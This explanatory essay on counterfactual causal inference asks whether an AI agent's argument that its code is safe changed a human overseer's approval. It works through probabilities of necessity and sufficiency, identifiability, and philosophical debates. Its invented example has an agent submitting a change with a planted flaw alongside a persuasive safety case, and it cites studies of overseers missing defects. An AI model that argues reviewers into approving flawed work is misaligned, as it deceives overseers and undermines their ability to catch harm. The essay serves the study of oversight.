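# Identifying what an individual overseer would have believed without an AI agent's argument

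## What does it mean to ask what an overseer would have concluded without the agent's argument?

An AI agent that writes software or runs experiments usually works under a human overseer, who reviews what the agent has done and decides whether to accept it. Often the agent also supplies an argument that the work is safe. If the overseer reads the argument and approves, the argument might have caused the approval, or the overseer might have approved anyway based on the work alone. To tell which, we have to compare the overseer's actual conclusion with the one the same overseer would have reached without the argument, which is hypothetical. The methods for answering such questions come mostly from epidemiology, law and economics, where people ask whether an exposure caused a particular illness or whether a message changed a particular vote.

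In an invented example, an agent submits a code change that contains a planted flaw, along with a few paragraphs arguing that the change is safe. One thousand overseers judge the change separately, and 500 of them, chosen at random, see the argument. Of the overseers who see it, 350 (70%) call the change safe, compared with 200 (40%) of those who do not.

Real overseers miss flaws of this sort. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 programmers oversee a coding agent whose code sometimes contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The defect went unresolved in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43 the programmer rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. But every participant had to use the agent, and nobody judged the same code with the agent's messages hidden, so the study doesn't show how much those messages contributed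 to the missed defects.

One particular overseer among the 350 in the invented example read the argument and said "safe". Would she have said "safe" without it?

### Association, intervention and counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), sorts causal questions into three levels, association, intervention and counterfactuals, and pairs them with seeing, doing and imagining. Questions about the flawed code change can be asked at each level, and it is easy to switch between levels without noticing.

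Association concerns what occurs together in records. Suppose a company's log of past reviews shows that approvals are more common among overseers who chose to open the agent's argument. The argument might have caused that pattern, but it might equally have arisen because more trusting overseers are also more likely to read the argument. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) gives an example of how records can mislead. Physicians at a clinic give one treatment to the oldest fifth of patients and an alternative to everyone else, and age itself affects recovery. With the example's one free number set at 0.1, the records show that nobody on the first treatment recovers, while 37.5% on the alternative do. Yet if the clinic gave everybody the first treatment, 40% would recover, against 30% if it gave everybody the alternative. The better treatment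 looks useless in the records because it goes to the patients least likely to recover.

Intervention concerns what happens when somebody decides who sees the argument. The random draw in the invented example does this, so the gap between 70% and 40% measures the argument's effect on the group. Showing the argument raises the share of "safe" verdicts by 30 percentage points. Experiments on AI assistance to human raters have the same form. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences, and compared those who worked alone with those who saw various kinds of output from an AI assistant. Results like these are relevant to policy questions, such as whether a company should let agents argue their case to reviewers at all.

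The question about the one overseer is a counterfactual. It takes what happened (she read the argument and said "safe") and changes one part while keeping the rest of what is known about her. Bareinboim and colleagues use a driver to show how this differs from a question about an intervention. "If I brake hard, will my vehicle avoid an accident?" is about the effect of an intervention that has not yet happened. "Was it the hard brake that prevented the accident?" is about a single past episode, and a good statistical answer to the first question may not settle it. In Pearl's ordering, a model that is sufficient to answer counterfactual questions is also sufficient to answer interventional and associational ones, but the reverse does not hold. The 70% and 40% do not by themselves settle what happened with this overseer.

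### Potential conclusions and response types

To state the counterfactual exactly, we need an object that contains both versions of the case, and a structural causal model does. In the definition Bareinboim and colleagues use, the model has background factors, whose values are set outside it; internal variables; a function for each internal variable that sets its value from other variables and background factors; and a probability distribution over the background factors. One setting of the background factors can represent one individual in one situation.

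For the code change the model can be very small. Let A be 1 if the overseer sees the argument and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if she concludes "safe" and 0 if she concludes anything else. The random draw sets A. A function f sets Y:

Y = f(A, U)

Here U stands for everything else about this overseer on this occasion that bears on her verdict: how well she knows the programming language, how tired she is, whether her eye happens to fall on the faulty line. To represent an intervention, one overrides whatever normally sets A, puts in a fixed value, and leaves f and U alone. For an overseer with background u this yields two values:

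Y(1) = f(1, u) and Y(0) = f(0, u)

These are her potential conclusions (statisticians call them "potential outcomes"), one with the argument and one without. Y(0) is her own conclusion, rather than that of a similar overseer, because the same u enters both expressions.

Potential conclusions are linked to data by a rule that Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the consistency condition. It states that if A in fact took the value a, then the observed Y equals Y(a). The conclusion an overseer actually reached is thus her potential conclusion for the condition that actually held. Without this rule, an observed conclusion would carry no information about either potential conclusion. Her potential conclusion for the other condition stays unobserved. Wu and Wang (2026), in *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, describe the two as having equal status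 before the event, after which one becomes factual and the other counterfactual.

U can affect a yes-or-no verdict in only four ways, however much detail it contains, because there are only four pairs of potential conclusions. Each pair defines a response type.

| | Without the argument: "safe" | Without the argument: not "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| **With the argument: "safe"** | safe either way | persuaded |
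| **With the argument: not "safe"** | put off | unsafe either way |

Economists who study persuasion use the same grid. *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences* (Jun and Lee, 2024), which mainly examines how a Chinese curriculum reform affected students' political attitudes, divides people into the already-persuaded, the treatment-persuadable, the treatment-contrarian and the never-persuadable. The treatment-contrarian correspond to "put off", and Jun and Lee mention distrust and annoyance at an overly manipulative message as possible reasons for their reaction. Similarly, an overseer who reads three confident paragraphs arguing that a change is harmless may well examine it more closely and find the flaw.

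A response type describes an overseer in a particular case, so the same person may be persuaded about one code change and safe either way about the next.

The overseer from the example saw the argument and said "safe", so by the consistency condition Y(1) = 1, which puts her in the upper row of the table. She is either persuaded or safe either way. The argument made the difference only if she is persuaded, but her verdict is consistent with both types.

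### Necessity, sufficiency, and both together

When nobody can tell which type an individual belongs to, we can still ask how common each type is. Tian and Pearl define three probabilities for this, with exposures and diseases in mind, among other things. Applied to overseers, the definitions are as follows.

The probability of necessity (PN) is the share, among overseers who saw the argument and said "safe", who would not have said "safe" without it:

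PN = P(Y(0) = 0 | A = 1, Y = 1)

The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share, among overseers who did not see the argument and did not say "safe", who would have said "safe" had they seen it:

PS = P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0, Y = 0)

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all overseers who are of the persuaded type:

PNS = P(Y(1) = 1, Y(0) = 0)

A hypothetical mix of types shows how these differ. Suppose that of the 1,000 overseers, 400 are persuaded, 300 safe either way, 100 put off and 200 unsafe either way, and that the random draw splits each type evenly. Among the 500 who see the argument, 200 persuaded and 150 safe-either-way overseers say "safe", matching the example's 350. Among the 500 who do not see it, 150 safe-either-way and 50 put-off overseers say "safe", matching its 200. PNS is then 400 out of 1,000, or 40%, and PN is 200 out of 350, about 57%. The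 300 who do not see the argument and do not say "safe" include 200 of the persuaded type and 100 who are unsafe either way, so PS is 200 out of 300, about 67%.

The three are connected. Every persuaded overseer either saw the argument and said "safe" or did not see it and did not say "safe", and so, as Tian and Pearl show,

PNS = P(A = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(A = 0, Y = 0) × PS

With the mix above, this gives 0.35 × 57% + 0.30 × 67%, which comes to 40%, as it should. If the draw is also truly random, so that seeing the argument is independent of an overseer's type, then PN equals PNS divided by 0.70 and PS equals PNS divided by 0.60. In the invented experiment, knowing the share of persuaded overseers would therefore be enough to determine all three. This shortcut fails where overseers choose for themselves whether to read the argument, because readers and non-readers may contain the types in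 different proportions.

Which of the three matters depends on the question about oversight. PN suits an auditor who is reviewing approvals that overseers gave after reading an agent's argument and wants to know how many depended on it. Wu and Wang describe PN as a probabilistic form of the legal "but-for" test, under which something counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. PS suits a safety team whose overseers currently see no arguments and that wants to know how many of those now refusing approval would grant it if agents could argue their case. PNS suits someone who wants to know what share of all overseers would approve with the argument but not without it, regardless of who actually saw it. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026), which deals with the governance of online communities, similarly matches necessity and sufficiency to the needs of different stakeholders.

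Studies of persuasion often report the persuasion rate, which is easy to confuse with PN and PS. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (2018) defines it as the fraction of people who take the desired action with the message, among those who would not take it without the message. This excludes people who needed no persuading. The paper distinguishes forward and backward versions, both restricted to people who received the message. The backward rate is calculated among those who took the action, and it is PN. The forward rate is calculated among those who would not have taken the action without the message. PS instead concerns people who never received the message. The forward rate and PS are equal in the population if a random draw decides who receives the message, but they can differ in records of overseers who chose what to read.

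None of these numbers describes an individual overseer. If PN is 57%, then 57% of the overseers with her record are of the persuaded type, and she either is or isn't one of them. Wu and Wang accordingly split Pearl's counterfactual level in two. The first part covers quantities such as PN, which require knowing how potential conclusions are jointly distributed across a population. The second covers what one individual would have done, which takes much stronger assumptions to learn.

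### What it takes for data to fix an answer

Data can be insufficient to answer a question because there are too few observations or because the observations are of the wrong kind. Identifiability concerns only the second problem. Following Shpitser and Pearl (2007), in *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested*, a quantity is identifiable from some data under some assumptions if it has the same value in every model that satisfies the assumptions and fits the data. To prove that a quantity is not identifiable, it is enough to find two models that satisfy the assumptions and agree on all the data but give the quantity different values.

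The invented experiment identifies the share of overseers who would say "safe" if everyone saw the argument. Sampling error aside, every model that fits the experiment puts that share at 70%. But Tian and Pearl note that frequency data alone do not identify PN, even when nothing confounds the comparison between overseers who saw the argument and those who did not. Testing a million overseers instead of a thousand would make the 70% and 40% estimates more precise, but it would not help identify PN. Data that do not identify a quantity may still limit it to a range, and added assumptions may narrow that range to a single value.

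### Fixing the conclusion and the contrast

An experimenter has only the overseer's report of their conclusion, usually a verdict and sometimes a rating too, although we have so far treated the conclusion as a yes or no that the experimenter can observe directly. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people choose which of two statements was correct and give their confidence from 0 to 100, both before and after reading AI-written arguments.

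The choice of measure affects who counts as persuaded. Suppose an overseer's confidence that the change is safe would be 55 without the argument and 95 with it. If any figure above 50 counts as "safe", her verdict is "safe" either way, even though the argument raised her confidence by 40 points. If the threshold is 90, she counts as persuaded. If overseers give ratings instead of verdicts, each one's two potential conclusions are numbers, and four types no longer cover the possibilities.

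What an overseer reports can also differ from what she does. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, average confidence was nearly as high for missed defects as for resolved ones (4.12 against 4.30 out of 5 in the first round, 3.94 against 4.22 in the second), while time on the task differed by almost a factor of two (5.8 minutes against 10.8). Partly for this reason, some researchers define belief through behaviour. In the causal models of *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. By that standard, an overseer believes the change is safe if she merges it as she would after seeing proof of its safety, and would not have merged it after seeing the flaw. This definition does not rely on self-report,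 but it contains a counterfactual of its own. In the invented example, the conclusion is the verdict the overseer submits, "safe" or not.

The phrase "without the argument" also needs a definition, because it can describe several situations. Jain and colleagues varied what their AI assistant displayed: search results, selected evidence, reasoning, judgments and confidence. Raters relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its explanation, labels and confidence, and trusted it more appropriately when it displayed only search results and evidence. So an overseer who loses the agent's reasoning but keeps the evidence may well reach a different verdict from one who loses both. In the invented example, the overseer has the same task and the same evidence in both conditions (the code change, the description of what it should do and the test results), but in one condition the agent's paragraphs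 arguing for safety are removed and nothing replaces them.

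## Why can a randomised experiment not answer the question for one overseer?

In the invented experiment, 70% of the overseers who see the agent's argument call the flawed change safe, compared with 40% of those who do not. Many mixes of response types would produce these two figures, including the two below.

| Response type | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| persuaded | 30% | 60% |
| put off | 0% | 30% |
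| safe either way | 40% | 10% |
| unsafe either way | 30% | 0% |

Overseers who see the argument say "safe" if it persuades them or if they would say "safe" either way. They are 30% + 40% = 70% of that group in Model A and 60% + 10% = 70% in Model B. Overseers who do not see the argument say "safe" if it would have put them off or if they would say "safe" either way. They are 0% + 40% = 40% of that group in Model A and 30% + 10% = 40% in Model B. If the random draw splits each type evenly, both models give 350 "safe" verdicts out of 500 with the argument and 200 out of 500 without it.

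In Model A, the argument persuaded 150 of the 350 overseers who read it and said "safe", so the probability of necessity (PN) for an overseer in this group is 0.43. In Model B, it persuaded 300 of the 350, so PN is 0.86. She would more likely than not have approved without the argument under Model A, but very probably would not have under Model B. Both models fit the experiment exactly but give different values of PN, so the experiment does not identify PN. It does not identify the other two probabilities either, since PNS is 30% in Model A and 60% in Model B, and PS is 50% in Model A and 100% in Model B.

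One persuaded overseer and one put-off overseer together give one "safe" verdict if both see the argument and one if neither does. An overseer who answers "safe" either way and one who answers "unsafe" either way give the same totals, so replacing the first pair with the second does not change the percentage of "safe" verdicts with or without the argument. Making this replacement 300 times in a population of 1,000 turns Model B into Model A, and stopping after 200 gives the hypothetical mix used earlier, which has a PN of 57%.

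The algebra behind this is short. Balke and Pearl (2013), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, a paper they first presented in 1994, write observed probabilities as linear constraints on the shares of response types. For the code change the constraints are:

persuaded + safe either way = 0.70

put off + safe either way = 0.40

persuaded + put off + safe either way + unsafe either way = 1

Three equations are not enough to determine the four unknown shares. If q is the share of overseers who are put off, the share persuaded is 0.30 + q and PN is (0.30 + q) / 0.70. The experiment does not determine q, but no share can be negative, so q lies between 0 and 0.30 and PN between 0.43 and 0.86.

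The two models also differ in how many verdicts the argument changes. In Model A it changes the verdicts of 30% of overseers, always towards "safe". In Model B it changes the verdicts of 90%, with 60% of overseers moving towards "safe" and 30% moving away from it. The experiment measures the net movement towards "safe", which is 30 percentage points in both models.

Even when an experiment finds an average effect of zero, individuals may have been affected. In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) describe a trial in which half the patients survive with a treatment and half survive without it. They give two models that fit these results. In the first, the treatment affects nobody, so a patient who took it and died would have had probability 0 of surviving without it. In the second, the treatment reverses every patient's outcome,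 saving half of them and killing the other half, so the same patient would have had probability 1 of surviving without it. By analogy, a safety team that found no difference between overseers with and without an agent's argument could not conclude that the argument had not changed any individual verdict.

### Averages and pairs

The underlying difficulty is that nobody can observe how the same "unit" (a person, a plot of land, a piece of equipment) responds to each of two treatments, so nobody can observe the effect of one treatment relative to the other on that unit. Paul Holland, in *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In his example, a fourth-grader spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. We can see the child's test score after one of the programmes but never after both.

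Holland emphasises the word "observe" because he thinks we can sometimes know something about the unobserved response. Someone who flicks a light switch may feel sure of what the light would have done otherwise, but that confidence depends on assumptions about the room, and a light that had been flickering for no apparent reason would undermine it. One of his two general solutions to the problem, which he calls the scientific solution, assumes some kind of sameness, for instance that a piece of laboratory equipment would respond today as it did last week. He regards such assumptions as untestable, though careful work can make them convincing. They are harder to defend for an overseer who has already read the argument once.

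His statistical solution gives up on the single unit and estimates an average over many. It works because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages:

average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

The two averages on the right can come from different groups of overseers, provided that overseers are assigned to the groups at random. The result equals the persuaded share minus the put-off share, which is 30% in both models (30% − 0% in Model A and 60% − 30% in Model B).

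PNS does not split up like this, because it depends on how the two conclusions pair up within each person. A coupling specifies this pairing, given the share of each conclusion under each condition. Models A and B are two couplings of the same 70% and 40%. De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, describe the resulting limit in medicine, where a randomised trial can show whether a treatment works in general but not whether Alice in particular would have been cured had her assignment been different. To answer the question about Alice, the analyst has to choose a coupling, and the trial cannot test that choice.

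### Which counterfactuals an experiment can reach

Experiments can be used to answer some counterfactual questions, and Shpitser and Pearl worked out which ones. They assume that a researcher has the results of every possible experiment on the variables in a problem and a correct diagram of which variables affect which. Their algorithm takes a counterfactual question and either returns a formula for the answer in terms of experimental results or fails. They prove that it fails only when no such formula exists, by showing that a pair of models like Models A and B can be constructed for every failure.

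Some counterfactual questions can be answered. If a treatment has only two values, experiments and ordinary records together determine how the people who chose it would have fared, on average, without it. We could therefore learn what share of the overseers who chose to read the argument would have said "safe" without it. PN also requires that the overseer said "safe" after reading the argument, which makes the question unanswerable. Shpitser and Pearl's medical equivalent of PN is the percentage of deaths among treated people that withholding the treatment would have prevented.

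The extra condition matters because an overseer's verdict after reading the argument is her Y(1), so asking about Y(0) among those with Y(1) = 1 involves both potential conclusions of the same person. In Shpitser and Pearl's terms, the question involves setting one variable to two conflicting values, and the responses to both values depend on the same background factors, U. Independence between variables can sometimes separate such a question into parts that experiments can measure. Here it can't, because the argument acts directly on the verdict and U affects the verdict both with and without the argument.

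With further assumptions, an experiment can sometimes answer a question it otherwise could not. Shpitser and Pearl note that experiments identify every counterfactual if the underlying model is linear. For example, suppose overseers gave confidence ratings and the argument added exactly 20 points to everyone's. An overseer who read it and reported 85 would have reported 65 without it. The assumption that everyone responds equally supplies the coupling between each overseer's ratings with and without the argument. Verdicts of "safe" or "not safe" can't follow such an equation, because an argument that raises the share of "safe" verdicts by 30 percentage points must change some overseers' verdicts and leave others' the same.

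### What "almost always" means in the causal hierarchy theorem

The gap between what experiments establish and what counterfactual questions require is normal, not an oddity of the yes-or-no verdicts in Models A and B. This follows from the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues prove for models with finitely many observed variables. The theorem concerns when complete knowledge at one of Pearl's three levels (association, intervention, counterfactuals) would settle every question at the level above. For a given structural causal model, the counterfactual level "collapses" to the interventional level if every other model with the same interventional results also gives the same counterfactual answers. An experimenter could then get those answers from any model that fitted the experiments, but the theorem shows that the levels almost never collapse.

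"Almost never" here means that if someone drew a structural causal model at random from all those with a given set of observed variables, using any smooth probability distribution, the probability that its levels collapse would be zero. Models in which the levels collapse do exist, just as a square's diagonal contains points even though it has no area.

In this small model, the experiment determines the mix of types only if the share of overseers who say "safe", either with the argument or without it, is exactly 0% or 100%. In the code change example, suppose that all overseers said "safe" with the argument and 40% did so without it. Then no overseer could be put off by the argument or say "unsafe" either way, and exactly 60% would have to be persuaded. We can picture each possible mix of the four types as a point in a tetrahedron with one corner for each type. The mixes that the experiment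 can determine contain at most two types and lie on four of the tetrahedron's edges, which have no volume.

The theorem describes the space of mathematically possible models, not which of them real overseers resemble, so someone with good grounds for a special assumption can still make that assumption. The theorem also doesn't imply that the undetermined part is large. In a drug example from the chapter, two models with identical experimental results differ by only half a percentage point on the counterfactual in question. The 43-point difference between Models A and B on PN comes from the particular figures of 70% and 40%.

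*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a related theorem that bears more directly on PN. It replaces zero probability with a topological notion of negligibility, and shows that experimental data determine PN, PS and PNS only in a negligible set of models. It also shows that any assumption strong enough to yield counterfactual probabilities from experimental ones in general cannot be verified statistically. The exceptional case above illustrates the difficulty. Even if all 500 overseers who saw the argument said "safe", the true share could be 99.9%, and no finite sample could establish that it was exactly 100%.

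### Would more evidence separate the two models?

Testing more people would only make the 70% and 40% estimates more precise. Models A and B assign the same probability to every possible result of a larger experiment, so no result can favour either model. More computing power wouldn't help either, because, as Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues point out, the limit comes from the kind of information the data contain.

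Different experiments on other overseers would not distinguish the two models either. A company could test other arguments, such as shorter ones or ones written by a different agent. Each new condition adds another potential conclusion per overseer, but the company still observes only one conclusion from each. Both models can therefore fit any results from the new experiments if we assume that overseers' responses to the new arguments are unrelated to their response types for the original one.

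*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) presents a criterion from Raghavan and Bareinboim, under which an experimenter can sample a counterfactual distribution only if this never requires running the same mechanism on the same unit with conflicting inputs. Measuring PNS would require this, since the same overseer would have to make the judgement both with the argument and without it. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) gives a method for choosing among possible studies according to their cost. In one worked example, on physical activity and diabetes, four of the five candidates are trials that somebody could run. The fifth is the probability that physical activity is both necessary and sufficient for diabetes, which the paper classes as an assumption because no trial can measure it.

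Recording more about each overseer can help somewhat. Suppose the experimenters also noted who knew the programming language well. If nobody in that group said "safe" without the argument, nobody in it could be put off by the argument, which would rule out some mixes. But among overseers whom the records do not distinguish, the pairs described earlier can still be exchanged, unless the share of the group saying "safe" is 0% or 100% either with or without the argument.

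Even a complete causal diagram would not answer the question. For the invented experiment, the diagram has an arrow from the argument (A) to the verdict (Y), and the random draw ensures that no hidden factor influences both. This diagram is complete and correct for both Model A and Model B, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. Shpitser and Pearl state the general result that whenever one variable directly affects another, neither the diagram nor all possible experiments will identify the joint distribution of the second variable's two potential values. Adding intermediate steps to the diagram doesn't remove the difficulty. If the argument affects the verdict by making overseers more or less suspicious, we would still need to know how suspicious one overseer would have been both with the argument and without it.

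*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) turns this freedom into a modelling procedure. It deals with Markovian models, where the background factors of different variables are independent, which rules out hidden confounding as the source of the freedom. The procedure separates what experiments can typically test from the choice of coupling, so an analyst can vary the coupling without changing any interventional result. The paper describes the choice as "arbitrary and unfalsifiable".

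The diagram does not show the reason for each response. Balke and Pearl illustrate this with two people, Ann and Bob, where Ann's attendance at a party influences Bob's. When she goes, he goes 90% of the time, and when she stays away, he stays away 90% of the time. Tonight neither is there. How likely is it that Bob would have come if Ann had? If he misses parties that Ann attends because he is sometimes ill or busy, the answer is 90%. If he misses them only when he is angry with her, and then does the opposite of whatever she does, the answer is 100%, because his absence tonight shows that he is not angry. The arrow from Ann to Bob and the percentages are the same in both cases.

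We could calculate PN for the overseer if we knew the function f that turns the argument and her background into a verdict, and the distribution of that background. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues do such a calculation for an imaginary drug whose mechanisms they specify completely, and find that it would have saved only about 2% of the untreated patients who died. They note that physicists and chemists can often determine mechanisms quite precisely under strict experimental conditions, but that this may be impossible for complex phenomena, especially those involving people.

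## Is there a fact about what the overseer would have concluded?

Models A and B give different numbers for how many overseers the argument persuaded, but both assign every overseer a definite conclusion in each condition, including the one she never faced. There may be no fact about what she would have concluded in that condition. Alan Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* quotes two stories by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker that show the difference between an answer nobody can discover and no answer at all. In the first, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, but someone runs off with it before they see how it landed. Tweedledee is certain it landed heads, Tweedledum is certain it landed tails, and one of them is right. In the second, someone takes the coin before the toss, and the two argue over how it would have landed. Stalnaker is little inclined to say that one of them must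 be right in this case.

There may be a fact about what the overseer would have concluded without the agent's argument, even though nobody can observe it, or there may be no such fact. One reason to doubt that it exists is that "without the argument" may describe more than one situation. Another is that even in a fully specified situation, her conclusion may depend partly on chance.

### What takes the argument's place

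Suppose an overseer has ten minutes to judge a code change. She spends four minutes on the agent's argument and six on the code, then says the change is safe. Whether the argument changed her verdict depends on how she would have spent those four minutes without it.

| Instead of the argument | Her conclusion | Did the argument make the difference? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, and still six minutes on the code | not "safe", because she cannot follow the code | yes |
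| a neutral summary of the change | "safe" | no |
| another agent's argument that the change is safe | "safe" | no |
| nothing, but all ten minutes on the code | not "safe", because she finds the flaw | yes |

She is of the persuaded type if she would otherwise get nothing in place of the paragraphs, and safe either way if she would get a summary. These results are consistent because each alternative has its own Y(0). PN also has a separate value for each alternative, and the 40% from the invented experiment applies only to overseers who get nothing in place of the paragraphs. The two rows marked "yes" also describe different problems. In the first, the argument helped her follow the code, while in the last it took up time in which she would have found the flaw.

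Medical researchers face the same choice. Höfler (2005) notes in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* that a trial comparing a new drug with a placebo estimates a different effect from one comparing it with an established drug. He also asks how long a heavy smoker who died of lung cancer at 54 would have lived without the cancer. The man might have lived much longer if he had never smoked, because his risk of heart disease would also have been lower, but his other risks would have remained if chemotherapy had cured the cancer. The question therefore has no single answer, and Höfler recommends evaluating the actions that would remove a cause or an outcome rather than its absence alone.

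A well-defined question about the overseer therefore specifies an intervention by stating who withholds the argument, what she sees instead, and how much time she has. Höfler also requires the alternative to be possible in principle for that individual at that moment. Hiding four paragraphs from her easily meets this requirement. "If the agent had not been trying to persuade her" is much less clear, because it leaves open what the agent would have written. Some epidemiologists object to limiting causal questions to things someone could change, and *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues for a more pluralistic approach. That dispute matters little here, because anyone who runs the review process can hide an argument.

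When overseers choose what to read, "if she had not read it" has another ambiguity. In *Counterfactual spaces*, Park, Yang and Icard (2026) give the example of a student who skipped a revision class and failed an exam. We can ask whether the student would have passed if somebody had forced them to attend, or if we had observed them attending. In the second case, the student may already have been more diligent. Similarly, an overseer who chose not to open the argument may have been more suspicious from the start than one who didn't read it because somebody hid it.

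No description settles every detail, such as the exact wording of a neutral summary. The remaining details matter only if they could change the overseer's verdict, and they probably couldn't if she finds the flaw within a minute. But if she is close to undecided, two equally neutral summaries might lead her to different verdicts, and then "with a neutral summary she would have said 'safe'" still has no clear truth value.

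### Chance in the overseer's judgement

Even if we specify the alternative exactly, the overseer's verdict without the argument might depend on whether she happens to look at the faulty line. If the prior state of the world determines where she looks, she has a definite Y(0), however hard it would be to work out. If nothing determines it, asking whether she has a definite Y(0) is like asking whether a toss that never took place has a definite outcome.

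The best-known philosophical accounts of counterfactuals, by Stalnaker and David Lewis, use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. In the rough statement that Hájek gives in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C holds in the most similar worlds where A holds. Stalnaker's logic selects one such world. In that world the overseer either says "safe" or does not, so one of these two conditionals is true:

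- Without the argument, she would have said "safe".
- Without the argument, she would not have said "safe".

Lewis denied that either "without the argument, she would have said 'safe'" or "without the argument, she would not have said 'safe'" has to be true. Several worlds without the argument can be equally similar to ours, and if her judgement is a matter of chance, she may say "safe" in some of them and not in others. Both conditionals are then false, and we can truly say only that she might have said "safe" and might not have. Stalnaker held that nothing determines which of the tied worlds to select, so one conditional or the other is true, but neither is definitely true. On Lewis's account, an overseer whose verdict is a matter of chance may belong to none of the four response types. On Stalnaker's account, she belongs to one of them, but there may be no definite fact about which.

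Hájek argues that most ordinary counterfactuals are false rather than indeterminate. If a coin toss is a chance process, "if the coin were tossed, it would land heads" is false even if the probability of tails is only one in a million. He takes quantum mechanics as evidence that nearly all everyday processes involve some chance. *Most Counterfactuals are False* (2007), a blog post about his paper, summarizes the argument in two steps. If there is any chance that A happens without C, then if A happened, C might not. And if C might not happen, it is false that C would happen.

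Hájek rejects the natural rule that a very probable outcome would happen. He uses 100 million tosses of a biased coin, but a thousand overseers are enough to show the problem. Suppose each has an independent 99% chance of saying "safe" without the argument. The rule implies that each overseer would say "safe", and therefore that all thousand would. But the probability that all thousand say "safe" is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. It is therefore very probable that at least one would not say "safe", so the rule also implies that at least one would not. We can avoid this contradiction by giving up the rule, as Hájek does, or by giving up the principle that if each of several things would happen, all of them would.

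Hájek reports that many philosophers of language think his conclusion must be wrong, while many philosophers of science accept it. He softens it by allowing that false counterfactuals are often reasonable to assert. For an auditor, how likely the overseer was to approve the change without the argument matters more than whether the counterfactual is strictly true. If she had one chance in a thousand of approving it, the auditor loses little by saying that she would not have, but with a 40% chance, that statement would leave out most of what we would want to know.

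Other philosophers defend definite answers even where chance is involved. In *Contra counterfactism*, Hájek attributes to Hawthorne, Stefánsson and others the view that for any supposition, there is one complete world that would have come about. Some of them add that basic, irreducible facts make claims about what would have happened true. Hájek finds these facts mysterious, because a fact that steered the toss one way would mean that the toss was not chancy. Defenders can answer that the fact need not steer anything, just as the fact that a real coin landed heads is compatible with its having been a fair toss. Even if they are right, an auditor cannot find out what the fact was.

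We can also put a probability on the overseer's verdict without assuming that there is a fact about what she would have concluded. Dorothy Edgington, whom Hájek (2014) quotes, holds that our confidence in a conditional "if A, then C" depends on the probability of C on the supposition that A. On this approach, if the overseer had a 40% chance of saying "safe" without the argument, we should be 40% confident that she would have said "safe" without it.

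### Dawid's objection and the replies

Statisticians had a related dispute, mostly about evidence. Dawid (2000), in *Causal inference without counterfactuals*, objected that we can never check assumptions about unobserved outcomes, even though our conclusions may depend on them. He distinguished the question of whether taking aspirin will help my headache from the question of whether my headache went away because I took it. He proposed to answer the first with Bayesian decision theory, which compares the probable results of each action without pairing up one person's outcomes under different actions. For overseers, the first question corresponds to whether showing the argument will raise approvals, and the second to PN.

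Dawid also called models that give each person a fixed pair of outcomes "fatalistic". Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, concedes that they look that way if the background factor u stands for a person's identity, because she then seems doomed to respond in a certain way. But u also includes her circumstances, even those that arise after the treatment. For an overseer, these would include a phone call that interrupts her as she reaches the faulty line. Counting circumstances removes the suggestion that she was born persuadable, but the model still assumes that a complete list of conditions would fully determine her response.

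Pearl uses Ohm's law to show that counterfactuals have empirical content. If we measure the current through a resistor and the voltage across it, the law lets us calculate what the voltage would have been with a different current. Nobody can pass both currents through the resistor at once, but experiments can test the law. He similarly reads the second aspirin question as a prediction about whether aspirin will help someone again after helping them once. Researchers could check this by following people through repeated headaches, provided the people themselves do not change.

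This makes the question testable but changes its meaning. Suppose every overseer has the same chances of saying "safe" and each verdict is independent of the last. Then an overseer's past response to an argument doesn't help predict her next one. Repeated trials could establish her chances of saying "safe", but not what she would have concluded on a particular occasion.

Pearl also argues that Dawid's warning is self-defeating, because wrong assumptions do no harm unless our conclusions have practical consequences, and we can then use those consequences to test the assumptions. An auditor's decision can be an exception. An auditor who cancels every approval that probably depended on the argument would cancel the 350 approvals under Model B but not under Model A. The choice of model therefore affects the company, but later events may not show which model was right.

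Höfler summarises the six other commentaries that the journal printed. Cox thought Dawid had gone much too far, while Shafer thought he had been too mild. Robins and Greenland replied that causal inference from observational studies requires counterfactuals. Rubin held that researchers do not always need to model the joint distribution of the two outcomes. This is true of average effects but not of PN. Greenland (2005), in *Author's response to comments on "Epidemiologic Measures and Policy Formulation"*, later called Dawid a moderate whose own methods are "isomorphic to counterfactuals", so that the difference is mostly in labels and emphasis. De Lara and Ganassali defend counterfactual reasoning, despite its untestable assumptions, as useful for defining fairness, harm and credit.

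Whether there is a fact about Y(0), the conclusion the overseer would have reached without the agent's argument, depends on how her judgement works. We can't observe Y(0), but that doesn't settle the question, since there is a fact about how a coin landed even if it landed out of sight.

### If each overseer has only chances

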